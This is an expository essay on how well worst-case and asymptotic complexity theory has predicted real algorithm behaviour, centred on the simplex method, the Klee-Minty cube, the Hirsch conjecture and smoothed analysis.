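# How well worst-case and asymptotic theory has predicted real algorithm behavior

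## What worst-case and asymptotic theorems say and leave out

The analysis of algorithms studies how much time, memory or other resources an algorithm needs. Charles Babbage predicted in 1864 that users of his planned Analytical Engine would look for the fastest way to calculate a result, and in 1947 Alan Turing proposed measuring a computation by counting its elementary operations. *Analysis of Algorithms*, a set of Princeton University lecture slides, starts its history of the field with these two men and dates the now dominant approach to the 1970s. In that approach, theorists bound the resources an algorithm uses on the worst possible input and describe how the bound grows with input size, without calculating a running time in seconds.

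Programmers use worst-case and asymptotic theorems to choose between methods, and some AI safety researchers now want to base guarantees about AI systems on similar theorems. How much to rely on such theorems depends partly on how well earlier ones matched the behavior of real programs.

### Input size and cost

A theorem about an algorithm's efficiency needs a measure of the input and a measure of the work. The input size, usually written n, is the length of the data, such as the number of items in a list to be sorted. For problems about whole numbers, theorists count binary digits. Decimal digits would work as well, because switching between the two changes the length only by a constant factor of about 3.32, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory* explains.

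Measuring a number by its length instead of its value makes a large difference. Suppose someone looks for a divisor of x by trying every candidate up to the square root of x. For x = 1,000,000, which has 20 binary digits, that takes about 1,000 divisions, and every two further digits double the work.

The measure of work depends on a cost model, a rule that assigns an amount of work to each operation. Analysts of sorting often count only comparisons between two items. In *An Introduction to the Analysis of Algorithms*, Sedgewick and Flajolet (2013) reason that the times for elementary operations differ by constant factors on most computers, so merge sort's running time should stay within a constant factor of the number of comparisons. Any theorem that converts comparisons into time depends on this assumption about the machine.

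### Worst case, average case and lower bounds

An algorithm can do very different amounts of work on two inputs of the same size. Insertion sort takes the items of a list one at a time and moves each one left past any larger items. For 1,000 items, it makes 999 comparisons if they are already in order, 499,500 if they are in reverse order, and about 250,000 on average if every order is equally likely.

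A worst-case bound limits the number of operations an algorithm performs on any input of a given size, so here it is 499,500. An average-case bound limits the expected number of operations when inputs follow a stated probability distribution. Tim Roughgarden (2020), in *Distributional Analysis*, considers the average-case approach well suited to prediction when the distribution is well understood, for example from plenty of recent and representative data.

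Users often don't know which inputs matter to them. Roughgarden (2020) points out in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)* that a good worst-case bound frees them from having to work this out, which is a real advantage for a general-purpose tool such as a programming language's default sorting routine. The drawback is that worst-case analysis assumes what Roughgarden calls the "Murphy's Law" model of data, in which the input is whatever would hurt the chosen algorithm most.

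All of these are upper bounds on the number of steps one algorithm takes. A lower bound on a problem means that no algorithm in some class can do better than a certain number of steps. Sorting has both kinds of bound, and they are nearly equal. Merge sort splits a list in half, sorts each half by the same method, and merges the results. The version that Sedgewick and Flajolet analyze makes 9,976 comparisons on 1,000 items, whatever their order.

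A list of n items can be in any of n! orders (n! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n), and in the worst case each comparison rules out at most half of the orders still possible. Any method that sorts by comparing items must therefore make at least log2(n!) comparisons on some input. For 1,000 items, this lower bound is 8,530 comparisons, and merge sort is within 17 percent of it.

The lower bound applies only to sorting algorithms that work by comparing items. If a list contains only zeros and ones, a program can count the zeros, write out that many zeros and fill the rest with ones. This takes time proportional to n but does not contradict the bound, because the program never compares items. More generally, Sedgewick and Flajolet say that searching for an algorithm that beats a known lower bound is futile, except perhaps by breaking one of the conditions behind the bound.

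### Growth rates and hidden constants

Such exact counts are unusual. Most theorems give an asymptotic bound, which describes how the number of operations T(n) grows as the input size n goes to infinity and leaves out constant factors and small inputs. T(n) = O(f(n)) means that there are positive constants c and n0 such that T(n) ≤ c·f(n) for every n ≥ n0. Reversing the inequality gives T(n) = Ω(f(n)), a lower bound on growth, and T(n) = Θ(f(n)) means that both bounds hold. The notation does not give the values of n0 or c, and c is called the hidden constant.

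Suppose that algorithm A takes 100·n·log2(n) steps and algorithm B takes n² steps. A is asymptotically better because n·log(n) grows more slowly than n². The actual counts are as follows.

| n | Steps for A | Steps for B | Fewer steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,322 | 100 | B, by a factor of 33 |
| 100 | 66,439 | 10,000 | B, by a factor of 6.6 |
| 1,000 | 996,578 | 1,000,000 | almost equal |
| 10,000 | 13.3 million | 100 million | A, by a factor of 7.5 |
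| 1,000,000 | 2 billion | 1 trillion | A, by a factor of 500 |

The counts meet at n = 996, the crossover size above which A, the asymptotically faster algorithm, beats the simpler B. B is the better choice for lists that never exceed a few hundred items, even though the asymptotic result is still true. A faster computer doesn't change the crossover size if it speeds up both algorithms equally. Raising the hidden constant in the formula for A from 100 to 1,000 increases the crossover size to about 13,700, and raising it to a million increases the crossover size to about 24.5 million.

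It is reasonable to leave out the constant, since it depends on the machine and on details of the program. Without it, the result applies on any platform, according to lecture slides from the University of Washington. The growth rate still gives an idea of how the algorithm will scale.

An O-bound is also only an upper limit. Algorithm A is O(n²) as well as O(n log n), so O-bounds alone cannot rank two algorithms. Θ removes that ambiguity, but according to the Princeton University slides, a Θ-bound usually still describes the worst case, and the actual input may be nothing like it.

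Robert Sedgewick, co-author of the textbook on analysis, raised a more practical objection in an email reproduced in the blog post *How To Avoid O-Abuse and Bribes* (2009). He argued that measurements can support or refute the hypothesis that a program's running time is approximately a·N·log(N), for some constant a, but not the claim that it is O(N log N). For an unknown program, he suggests assuming a running time of about a·N^b. The experimenter runs the program at sizes N and 2N, gets b from the ratio of the two times, and then solves for a.

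Princeton University's *Analysis of Algorithms*, a second set of slides with that title, applies a version of this to selection sort, which repeatedly picks out the smallest remaining item. A hundred runs took 14.4 seconds at n = 4,000 and 58.9 seconds at n = 8,000. Growth by the same factor would give 240.9 seconds at n = 16,000, and the measured time was 239.2 seconds.

The same gap appears in machine learning theory, where "input size" often means the number of training examples. According to course notes from the University of British Columbia, a purely asymptotic result doesn't show whether the approximation becomes good after 20 examples or only after 100 billion.

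### Polynomial time, exponential time and NP-completeness

The main distinction in the theory is between polynomial and exponential growth. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if, for some constants c and d, it takes at most c·n^d steps on every input of size n. Doubling the input size multiplies that bound by 2^d. In an example from TU Delft's *Algoritmiek Computational Tractability 01*, an algorithm that takes 40n³ steps slows down by a factor of 8.

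If an algorithm takes exponential time, such as 2^n steps for n items, each added item doubles the running time. At a billion steps per second, it takes 18 minutes for n = 40, more than 36 years for n = 60 and about 38 million years for n = 80. An algorithm that takes n³ steps would finish the n = 80 input in half a millisecond.

Theorists often treat "polynomial" as a synonym for "feasible", a convention called the Cobham-Edmonds thesis. Taken literally, it is odd, since n^100 is a polynomial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes give the usual replies. One reply is that when a problem has a polynomial algorithm, further effort has almost always produced one with a reasonable constant and exponent, say a constant below 1,000 and an exponent below 7. Another is that in many circumstances the worst case measures difficulty more reliably than the average case, unless one can make fairly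 specific assumptions about likely inputs.

For many important problems, nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm. Many of these are in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* compares them to a jigsaw puzzle, which may take a painstaking search to solve but only a glance to check. The standard example is SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula is true for some choice of true and false values for its variables.

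Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin discovered in the early 1970s that every problem in NP can be translated in polynomial time into certain problems in NP, including SAT. These are called NP-complete problems, and a polynomial algorithm for any one of them would yield polynomial algorithms for all of NP. Any problem with this consequence is called NP-hard, whether or not it belongs to NP itself. Theorists now know thousands of NP-complete problems, including the question of whether a given Minesweeper board is consistent.

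The conjecture that no such algorithm exists is called P ≠ NP, where P is the class of problems with polynomial algorithms. Nobody has proved it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* notes that many regard it as the most fundamental conjecture in theoretical computer science. Other results use conjectures like this as hardness assumptions, which are unproved statements that some problem has no fast algorithm. If such an assumption is false, the results that depend on it lose their support.

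Roughgarden notes that if P ≠ NP, every algorithm for an NP-hard problem gives a wrong answer on some inputs, takes more than polynomial time on some inputs, or both. This does not establish how common those inputs are or whether they occur in practice.

### What a theorem is for

Roughgarden distinguishes three goals for the analysis of algorithms. The first, performance prediction, is to explain or forecast how an algorithm behaves in practice. The second is to identify optimal algorithms, or at least to say which of two is better. The third is to develop new algorithms. Once researchers agree on a measure of performance, they start inventing methods that score better on it.

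These goals need different information, so a theorem can help with one and be useless for another. Growth rates are enough to rank algorithm A above algorithm B for very large inputs, but predicting A's running time also requires the hidden constant, an accurate model of how long operations take on the machine, and some knowledge of the inputs. Roughgarden judges that a worst-case bound predicts running time accurately only when that time varies little between inputs of the same size, as it does for merge sort. Insertion sort can take anywhere from 999 to 499,500 comparisons on 1,000 items. Some algorithms vary far more, including the simplex method for linear programming, which is the best-known mismatch between a worst-case bound and practice.

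A worst-case bound can help someone find a good algorithm even if nobody would use it to predict a running time. Roughgarden credits worst-case analysis with thousands of new algorithms, many of them useful in practice.

It is unfair to fault a theorem for not predicting running time if its purpose was to classify problems by difficulty. Inferring a running time from such a theorem is also a mistake, and probably the more common one. Sedgewick and Flajolet treat worst-case growth as the first step in a longer process, and later work adds the details of the program, the computer and the data.

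### Preconditions

A theorem about algorithms has preconditions, and its conclusion follows if they hold. Preconditions include hardness assumptions and assumptions about the input, the machine, the opponent or the training process. For example, the lower bound for sorting assumes that the algorithm only compares items, and the average-case result for insertion sort assumes that every input order is equally likely.

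A theorem with a weak precondition, such as "the input is a list of n items", applies almost everywhere, but its conclusion tends to be weak because it has to cover the worst possible list. A stronger precondition, such as "the list is already nearly in order", supports a much better conclusion, but users can rely on that conclusion only when their input meets the precondition.

*Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) describes a tradeoff in how much to assume about the input. With few assumptions, the limits on what any algorithm can achieve are pessimistic. More assumptions give better results, but the algorithms then work only for users who know that the assumptions hold. The work tries to avoid this tradeoff by learning a good algorithm from past examples of the problem, which requires having such examples and assumes that future ones will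 resemble them.

Sometimes an algorithm has several theorems that rest on different assumptions, so some guarantees hold even when an assumption fails. The cover tree, a data structure for finding a point's nearest neighbor among n stored points, always takes up space proportional to n. Its search time is guaranteed to be proportional to log(n) only if the distances between the points satisfy a condition that limits their effective dimension. Such sets of results are harder to produce because the theorist has to work both with an assumption and without it.

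Some preconditions are also easier to check than others. One pass over a list shows whether it contains only zeros and ones. But no test on today's data can establish that next year's inputs will follow the same distribution, and the failure of many clever people to find a fast algorithm does not prove that none exists.

### Comparing a theorem with a running program

"The theory was right" can mean several things. The most demanding test is whether the theorem predicted the absolute cost, in steps or seconds, to within a small factor. A looser test is whether the algorithm with the better bound was faster on the inputs people actually had. Another is whether cost rose by the predicted factor when the input doubled. Some theorems establish only that a bad input exists, which remains true even if no user ever encounters it.

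Correctly predicting algorithms' growth rates does not imply correctly predicting which algorithm is faster. On lists of 100 to 400 items, the measured growth rates of algorithms A and B would match their formulas exactly, but the algorithm with the lower growth rate would be slower.

The direction of an error also matters. If the error is pessimistic, the program does better than the bound, and the usual harm is that people pass over a good method or waste effort guarding against a problem that never occurs. An optimistic error means the program uses more time or memory than expected, or a system fails in a way its designers thought a proof had ruled out. This can do far more harm, and users may learn of the error only when the failure happens.

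When a prediction based on a correctly proved theorem fails, the proof helps locate the faulty assumption. If what happened contradicts the theorem's conclusion, at least one precondition was false. If the program merely did better than its worst-case bound, every precondition may have been true, and the faulty assumption is one the reader added, such as that ordinary inputs resemble the worst one or that the input sizes in use lie above the crossover size. In either case, one can name the assumption and ask whether anybody could have checked it beforehand.

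## The simplex method: slow in theory, fast in use

Linear programming finds the largest or smallest possible value of a weighted sum of variables, subject to limits on other weighted sums of those variables. Businesses use it for scheduling, logistics and finance. George Dantzig devised the simplex method for solving these problems in 1947. People still use it, although theorists have known since 1972 that it can take exponential time.

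### Corners, edges and pivots

Suppose a bakery makes x trays of bread and y trays of cake a day and earns $30 per tray of bread and $40 per tray of cake. The oven holds 8 trays a day, so x + y ≤ 8. Bread takes one hour of work per tray and cake takes three, and the staff have 18 hours, so x + 3y ≤ 18. The flour supply limits bread to 6 trays, so x ≤ 6. Neither x nor y can be negative. The linear program is to maximize 30x + 40y subject to these five inequalities.

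The points (x, y) that satisfy all five form a pentagon, called the feasible region. Points with equal profit lie on a straight line, and raising the profit slides this line across the pentagon. The last place it touches always includes a corner, so it is enough to compare corners.

| Corner (bread, cake) | Profit |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | $0 |
| (6, 0) | $180 |
| (6, 2) | $260 |
| (3, 5) | $290 |
| (0, 6) | $240 |

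The bakery should make 3 trays of bread and 5 of cake. Larger programs have too many corners to list. If each of 50 variables can be anything from 0 to 1, the feasible region is a 50-dimensional cube with 2^50 corners, or about 1.1 quadrillion.

The simplex method examines only some of them:

1. Start at any corner.
2. Check the edges that lead away from it. If none of them improves the total, stop.
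3. Otherwise, follow an edge that does improve it to the corner at its other end, and go back to step 2.

The method can safely stop at a corner when no edge from it leads to a better total. Because the feasible region has no dents, no other point in the region can be better.

Each move from corner to corner is a pivot. With d variables, a corner is a point where d of the inequalities hold with equality. A pivot releases one of them and moves until a different inequality stops it. At (0, 0), for example, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0 hold with equality. Releasing y ≥ 0 lets y grow until the limit on working hours stops it at (0, 6).

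Often several edges improve the total, and a pivot rule chooses between them. Dantzig's original rule picks the variable with the largest gain per unit. Here that is cake, and the method goes from (0, 0) to (0, 6) to (3, 5) in two pivots. Bland's rule numbers the variables and picks the lowest-numbered one that improves the total. If bread is numbered first, the method goes from (0, 0) to (6, 0) to (6, 2) to (3, 5) in three pivots.

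For this reason, Bach, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Smoothed Analysis*, recommend thinking of the simplex method as a class of algorithms. They use the number of pivots as a stand-in for running time, as theorists usually do.

### The Klee-Minty cube

In 1972, Victor Klee and George Minty published a family of linear programs on which Dantzig's rule leads through every corner. The feasible region is a slightly squashed cube. Bach and colleagues describe a version that has the same effect on Bland's rule. In three dimensions, with a squashing factor of 1/4, the task is to maximize x3 subject to

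- 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1
- x1/4 ≤ x2 ≤ 1 − x1/4
- x2/4 ≤ x3 ≤ 1 − x2/4

At each corner, every variable is at its lower or upper limit, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 corners. Under Bland's rule, the method switches the lowest-numbered variable whose switch increases x3. Starting from (0, 0, 0), it makes the following moves.

| Pivot | Variable switched | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
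| 1 | x1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| 2 | x2 | 1 | 3/4 | 3/16 |
| 3 | x1 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 4 | x3 | 0 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 5 | x1 | 1 | 3/4 | 13/16 |
| 6 | x2 | 1 | 1/4 | 15/16 |
| 7 | x1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The method visits all 8 corners, and x3 rises at every step. The first four corners are on the bottom face. Pivot 4 moves up to the top face, where the remaining pivots follow the bottom route in reverse. A fourth variable would double the route again in the same way.

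The cube with d variables has only 2d inequalities, but the method visits all 2^d corners, which takes 2^d − 1 pivots. For d = 50, a computer doing a million pivots per second would need almost 36 years.

The length of the route depends heavily on the pivot rule. The best corner, (0, 0, 1), is next to the starting corner, so switching x3 first would have reached it in one pivot. If the method picks at random among the improving edges, the average number of pivots on a Klee-Minty cube grows only in proportion to d².

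Researchers responded by looking for a better rule. In 1979, W. H. Cunningham proposed one that takes the variables in rotation, to avoid the slowdown on cubes like this one. Around 1980, Norman Zadeh proposed favoring the variable that the method has used least often, and offered $1,000 for a proof that the rule is fast or a family of programs on which it is slow. Researchers eventually found families on which each of these rules is slow, and by now they have found them for essentially every well-studied rule. The best worst-case bound proved for any pivot rule is subexponential, meaning that it grows more slowly than 2^n but faster than any polynomial.

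### Pivot counts on real problems

Dantzig had also expected trouble. In a passage from his 1963 textbook, quoted in Ziegler's *Who Solved the Hirsch Conjecture?*, he reasoned that one might expect the method to be inefficient because it could do "considerable wandering" along the outside edges before reaching the best corner.

In practice, the method did much better than that. In the same book, Dantzig reported that problems with fewer than 50 equations and 200 variables usually took fewer than 1.5 pivots per equation, or under 75 pivots for a problem with about 50 equations, and rarely took as many as three per equation. Bach and colleagues cite six sources, published between 1956 and 2023, for the observation that the number of pivots in practice grows linearly with the size of the problem.

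This record is consistent with the Klee-Minty theorem, since ordinary scheduling problems need not resemble a squashed cube. But it doesn't guarantee that the method will be fast on new kinds of problems. Bach and colleagues point out that people keep applying linear programming to new areas and may reasonably fear that the method will do worse there.

Theorists therefore wanted to explain why real problems are easy. In the 1970s and 1980s they proved polynomial bounds on the average number of pivots for random linear programs, but random programs are structured very differently from real ones. Later attempts include smoothed analysis, which adds small random noise to the worst input, and the "by the book" analysis of Bach and colleagues, which also models how solvers implement the method.

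### Two polynomial rivals

In 1979, Leonid Khachiyan showed that the ellipsoid method solves linear programs in polynomial time. The method starts with an ellipsoid, or stretched ball, so large that it must contain a solution, and checks its center. If the center violates one of the inequalities, the method discards the half of the ellipsoid on the wrong side. If the center satisfies them all, the method discards the half where the quantity being optimized is worse. It then encloses the remaining half in a new ellipsoid and repeats.

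The ellipsoid method turned out to be far too slow to replace the simplex method, as it should have done by the standard that treats "polynomial" as "feasible". Each cut through the center shrinks the ellipsoid's volume by a factor that depends only on the number of variables. With 1,000 variables, the new volume is about 99.95 percent of the old one. Gaining one binary digit of accuracy per variable means halving the ellipsoid's width in every direction, which divides its volume by 2^1000. That takes about 1.4 million steps, and each step updates a table of a million numbers.

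The ellipsoid method takes about as long on easy problems as its worst-case bound allows, while the simplex method almost never comes near its worst-case bound. Comparing the two bounds ranked the methods wrongly for practical use because only the ellipsoid bound was a realistic estimate of running time.

Narendra Karmarkar's algorithm of 1984 was the first polynomial method that was also reasonably efficient. It is an interior-point method, meaning that it moves through the inside of the feasible region instead of along its edges. Many later versions follow a curve called the central path. To minimize a cost c·x over nonnegative variables, they look for the point that minimizes

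c·x − μ·(log x1 + log x2 + ... + log xn)

subject to the program's equations. The logarithms impose a penalty that grows without limit as any variable approaches zero, and this keeps the point away from the boundary. The method then lowers μ in stages, which weakens the penalty, and the point moves toward an optimal solution. Each step requires solving a system of linear equations, so it costs more than a pivot, but large problems usually need far fewer steps.

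The theory was useful here because the search for a polynomial bound led to a practical algorithm, which is the third of Roughgarden's goals for the analysis of algorithms. *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* (Dadush, Koh and colleagues, 2026) reports that interior-point methods also have the best worst-case bounds among weakly polynomial algorithms for general linear programs.

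Interior-point methods have not displaced the simplex method, which Bach and colleagues describe as still an essential part of all linear programming software. For their 2025 work, they read the source code of the open-source solvers HiGHS and Glop, studied the manuals of the commercial solvers Gurobi and MOSEK, and talked with developers. Both commercial solvers include simplex and interior-point methods. Gurobi can run the two in parallel on separate processor cores and return the first answer.

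The simplex method remains useful partly because it can restart from an earlier solution. If the bakery's oven loses a shelf, the new best corner is usually close to the old one, and a few pivots may be enough to get there. This matters most when some variables must be whole numbers, because a solver then works through a long series of linear programs that differ only slightly.

### The Hirsch conjecture

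The Klee-Minty cube has a short route to the best corner, but the pivot rule did not follow it. This leaves open whether a short route always exists. If some problems have none, no pivot rule can make the simplex method fast on them.

The relevant quantity is the diameter of the feasible region, the smallest number of edges that is enough to get from any corner to any other. In 1957, Warren Hirsch conjectured that a region with d dimensions and n facets (flat sides) has a diameter of at most n − d. An ordinary cube has 3 dimensions and 6 facets, so the bound is 3, which is exactly the number of edges needed to get from one corner to the opposite one. A 50-dimensional cube has 100 facets and a diameter of 50, and squashing it changes neither number.

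The conjecture stood for more than 50 years. In *A counterexample to the Hirsch conjecture* (2010), Francisco Santos constructed a bounded region, or polytope, with 43 dimensions and 86 facets whose diameter is at least 44, one more than Hirsch's limit. Researchers have since found counterexamples in dimensions as low as 19, according to Epoch AI's *The Hirsch Conjecture in Dimension 4*.

None of this threatened the simplex method. *A Curved-Path Refinement of the Kalai--Kleitman Diameter Bound* (2026) notes that all counterexamples known in September 2026 exceeded Hirsch's limit only slightly. A polynomial pivot rule requires only that the diameter be at most some polynomial in n and d, such as n³. The claim that such a polynomial exists is called the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. In 2010, the mathematician Gil Kalai ran an online collaboration to prove or disprove it, without success.

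Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* that OpenAI released an AI-generated proof on November 24, 2026, that the polynomial Hirsch conjecture is false. The proof constructs a family of polytopes whose diameter grows faster than any fixed power of the number of facets. This holds even if each step may go between any two corners of the same low-dimensional face, instead of only along an edge. The proof has a certificate from Lean, a program that checks every logical step.

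If two corners of such a polytope are as far apart as possible, and the simplex method starts at one while the total to be maximized is highest at the other, every route along the edges is superpolynomially long. No pivot rule that moves only between exact corners can therefore be polynomial in the worst case, including randomized rules and rules that nobody has invented yet. Earlier results had ruled out pivot rules one at a time.

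### Why the refutation changes little in practice

Sophie Huiberts, a mathematician who studies the simplex method and co-authored *Beyond Smoothed Analysis*, considers the practical relevance limited for two reasons, which she gives in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*.

One reason is size. The smallest polytope in the construction has dimension 10^(10^19), a figure Huiberts got from an AI system. Writing this number out takes about 10^19 digits, or ten billion gigabytes at one byte per digit, and no computer could store a linear program with that many variables. Someone may find much smaller examples, as happened after Santos's result, so this reason could weaken.

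Huiberts gives more weight to the other reason, that real solvers do not move between exact corners. They calculate with rounded numbers and accept a solution that violates the limits by up to a small tolerance, commonly about one millionth. They also use this tolerance to change the problem on purpose. Bach and colleagues found that every major modern simplex solver can add small random amounts to the limits. For the bakery, the solver might replace the limit of 8 trays with 8.0000007. The corners it visits then belong to a slightly different region from the one the user described.

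Developers adopted this trick, called perturbation, because it made solvers faster, although little theory explained why it worked. Bach and colleagues proved that a simplex method with perturbed limits takes an expected polynomial number of pivots if the program is sensibly scaled. Huiberts observes that this result and the refutation together mean that perturbation provably speeds up the simplex method. Perturbation avoids the more than polynomial number of pivots that a method restricted to the exact corners needs in the worst case.

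The theorem about diameters is correct, but it assumes exact corners. That assumption does not hold for the software in use, which can be confirmed in a solver's manual.

The restriction to edges also matters. Earlier in 2026, Natura's *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* showed that a route of polynomial length always exists when walks can also cut through the interior, in any direction that an edge could take if the limits had different values. But a proof that a short route exists does not provide a fast way to find it.

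### A strongly polynomial algorithm

The other result OpenAI released on November 24 concerns linear programming by any method. The ellipsoid and interior-point methods are only weakly polynomial, which means their number of steps is bounded by a polynomial in n, d and L, where L is the number of bits needed to write down the program's numbers. If the bakery's profit on cake changes from $40 to $40.000001, the number of variables and limits stays the same, but L and the bound on the number of steps both go up.

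A strongly polynomial algorithm has no such dependence. Under the definition Dadush and colleagues use, the number of additions, subtractions, multiplications, divisions and comparisons must be bounded by a polynomial in the dimensions of the program alone. The numbers in the calculation must also stay polynomial in length, because repeated multiplication can double a number's length at each step, so even a short calculation could produce numbers too long to write down.

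The mathematician Stephen Smale put the search for such an algorithm on a 1998 list of problems for the next century. Researchers had already found algorithms for special cases, including Nimrod Megiddo's in 1983 for deciding whether a set of inequalities with at most two variables each has a solution, and Éva Tardos's in 1985 for sending goods through a network at the lowest cost.

For general linear programs, Allamigeon, Benchimol, Gaubert and Joswig proved in 2018 that the most popular approach, interior-point methods that follow the standard central path, cannot be strongly polynomial. As Dadush and colleagues explain, each step of such a method follows a straight segment close to the central path. For some families of linear programs, the path bends so often that any chain of straight segments near it must have exponentially many pieces. A later proof extended this result to the other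 penalty functions that such methods normally use.

*OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's algorithm is strongly polynomial for all linear programs and uses no randomness, and that OpenAI formalized the key claims in Lean. This solves Smale's problem. Given the other theorems, the algorithm cannot simply walk along the edges of the given region or follow its central path.

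An algorithm with a polynomial bound that does not depend on L would not necessarily give bakeries or airlines their answers sooner. Commercial solvers normally store each number in 64 bits, which already limits the length of the numbers, so removing L from the bound mostly helps with inputs that these solvers never receive. A polynomial bound can also have a large exponent or hidden constant, and the algorithm would have to compete with the simplex method, which usually needs only a few pivots per constraint.

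## Smoothed analysis as an explanation of the simplex method's speed

The Klee-Minty cube proves that the simplex method can take exponential time, yet on real problems the method needs roughly as many pivots as there are variables and constraints. One possible reason is that slightly changing a slow input makes it fast to solve, so slow inputs don't arise by accident. Smoothed analysis makes this idea precise. It adds small random noise to each input, averages the algorithm's running time over that noise, and takes the largest average across all inputs.

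Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced smoothed analysis in 2001. In the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *What is smoothed analysis?*, Spielman recalls that they tried to improve the simplex method and failed, but noticed that the inputs that slowed it down were very hard to construct and looked bizarre even in three dimensions. Teng described their result by saying that nobody could build a slow example while wearing boxing gloves.

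### The worst input plus noise

Let T(x) be the cost of an algorithm on input x. Spielman and Teng (2008), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, compare three measures of cost for inputs of a given size:

- Worst-case cost: the maximum of T(x) over all x
- Average-case cost: the expected value of T(x) when x comes from a stated distribution
- Smoothed cost: the maximum over all x of E[T(x + σ·g)]

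Here x is scaled to size at most 1, g is a list of independent random numbers from the standard bell curve, and E is the expected value over g. An opponent who knows the algorithm picks x, and then noise of typical size σ shifts every number in it. The smoothed cost approaches the worst-case cost as σ shrinks to 0, and approaches an average-case cost when σ is large enough that x hardly matters.

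Suppose the input is a single number. An algorithm takes 2^50 steps, or about 10^15, if that number lies in a certain interval of width 10^-15, and 100 steps otherwise. With σ = 0.01, the noisy input lands in the interval with probability at most 4 × 10^-14, so the smoothed running time is only about 145 steps. If the slow interval were 0.001 wide, the smoothed running time would be about 45 trillion steps. A low smoothed running time therefore means that slow inputs are rare near every input.

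An average-case bound does not establish this, because a neighborhood of slow inputs can be very unlikely under the chosen distribution. For linear programs with purely random coefficients, Karl Heinz Borgwardt proved a bound on the average number of pivots proportional to d^1.5·√(log n) for d variables and n constraints, as Dadush and Huiberts (2020) recount in *A Friendly Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method*. Ignoring the constant, that is about 2,600 pivots for d = 100 and n = 1,000, which is close to what people see in practice. But real linear programs look nothing like random ones, so the agreement explains little.

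In the smoothed version, the opponent picks a linear program, and noise then changes every coefficient and limit. The bakery's limit on working hours, x + 3y ≤ 18, might become 1.002x + 2.997y ≤ 18.004. The simplex method has polynomial smoothed complexity if its expected number of pivots is at most a polynomial in n, d and 1/σ.

### Counting the corners of a shadow

Spielman and Teng analyzed the shadow vertex rule, a pivot rule whose path is simple to describe geometrically. The method starts at a corner that is best for some other objective, then gradually changes that objective into the real one. Whenever a neighboring corner becomes better, the method pivots to it.

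In the bakery problem, (0, 0) is the best corner for the objective −x − y. The blend is (1 − λ)(−x − y) + λ(30x + 40y), with λ rising from 0 to 1. As λ passes 1/41, the coefficient of y, the amount of cake, becomes positive and the method moves to (0, 6). At λ = 1/26, it moves to (3, 5), which remains the best corner until λ = 1.

With more variables, one can project the feasible region onto the plane spanned by the two objectives. The projection is a polygon called the shadow. Every corner the method visits lands on the shadow's outline, so the method makes at most as many pivots as the shadow has corners. That number is exponential in the worst case, and smoothed analysis has to show that noise makes it small.

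Dadush and Huiberts bound the number of corners of the shadow using a companion polygon that has one edge for each corner. This polygon fits inside a circle with a radius only slightly above 1, so its perimeter is not much more than 2π. They prove that, because of the noise, any edge with a reasonable chance of appearing has an expected length of at least about σ²/(d²·√(log n)). Dividing the perimeter by this length shows that the expected number of edges, and therefore of corners, is at most about d²·√(log n)/σ².

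This count overestimates the number of edges when most are much longer than the minimum. In *Upper and Lower Bounds on the Smoothed Complexity of the Simplex Method*, Huiberts, Lee and Zhang (2025) count edges longer and shorter than a threshold t separately. At most about 2π/t edges can be longer than t. If the far end of a short edge is at least a distance γ from the line through the previous edge, the polygon turns by an angle of at least γ/t between the two edges. All the turns add up to 2π, so there are at most about 2πt/γ short edges. Setting t = √γ makes the two bounds equal.

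Bach and Huiberts (2025), in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method*, changed the algorithm as well as the proof. Their version picks the starting objective at random, which makes the projection plane random too. Their proof therefore doesn't need noise in the data to keep the plane from lining up badly with the feasible region, as earlier proofs did.

### From 10^428 pivots to 10^8

Spielman and Teng's original bound is O(σ^-30·d^55·n^86). For a program with d = 100 variables, n = 1,000 constraints and σ = 0.01, the bound is 10^60 × 10^110 × 10^258 = 10^428 pivots, ignoring constants. Each corner corresponds to a choice of 100 constraints out of 1,000, so there are at most about 10^140 corners. The bound is vacuous at this size, because any method that never revisits a corner satisfies it. With ten constraints per variable and the same σ, the bound is smaller than the number of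 such choices only above about 3,600 constraints.

The exponents are so large because of how the proof handles the starting corner. The bound on the shadow alone is about σ^-6·d^3·n, or 10^21 here. To get a bound for a complete algorithm, Spielman and Teng had to apply the shadow bound with a far smaller noise level, about σ^5/(d^8.5·n^14). Raising that to the power −6 produces most of the exponents. They called the polynomial "quite large" and said they had not tried to reduce it.

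Later work did. The table gives the part of each bound that depends on σ for d = 100 and n = 1,000, again ignoring constants.

| Bound | Leading term | σ = 0.01 | σ = 10^-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spielman and Teng | σ^-30·d^55·n^86 | 10^428 | 10^608 |
| Dadush and Huiberts | σ^-2·d^2·log^1/2(n) | 3 × 10^8 | 3 × 10^20 |
| Huiberts and colleagues | σ^-3/2·d^13/4·log^5/4(n) | 4 × 10^10 | 4 × 10^19 |
| Bach and Huiberts | σ^-1/2·d^11/4·log^7/4(n) | 9 × 10^7 | 9 × 10^10 |

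The third bound is worse than the second at σ = 0.01 because it has a higher power of d, but its lower power of 1/σ helps when σ is smaller. Small values of σ matter more, since the noise is supposed to leave the structure of the problem intact. With 100 variables and rows scaled to length 1, a typical coefficient is at most about 0.1, so σ = 0.01 already means errors of 10 percent or more.

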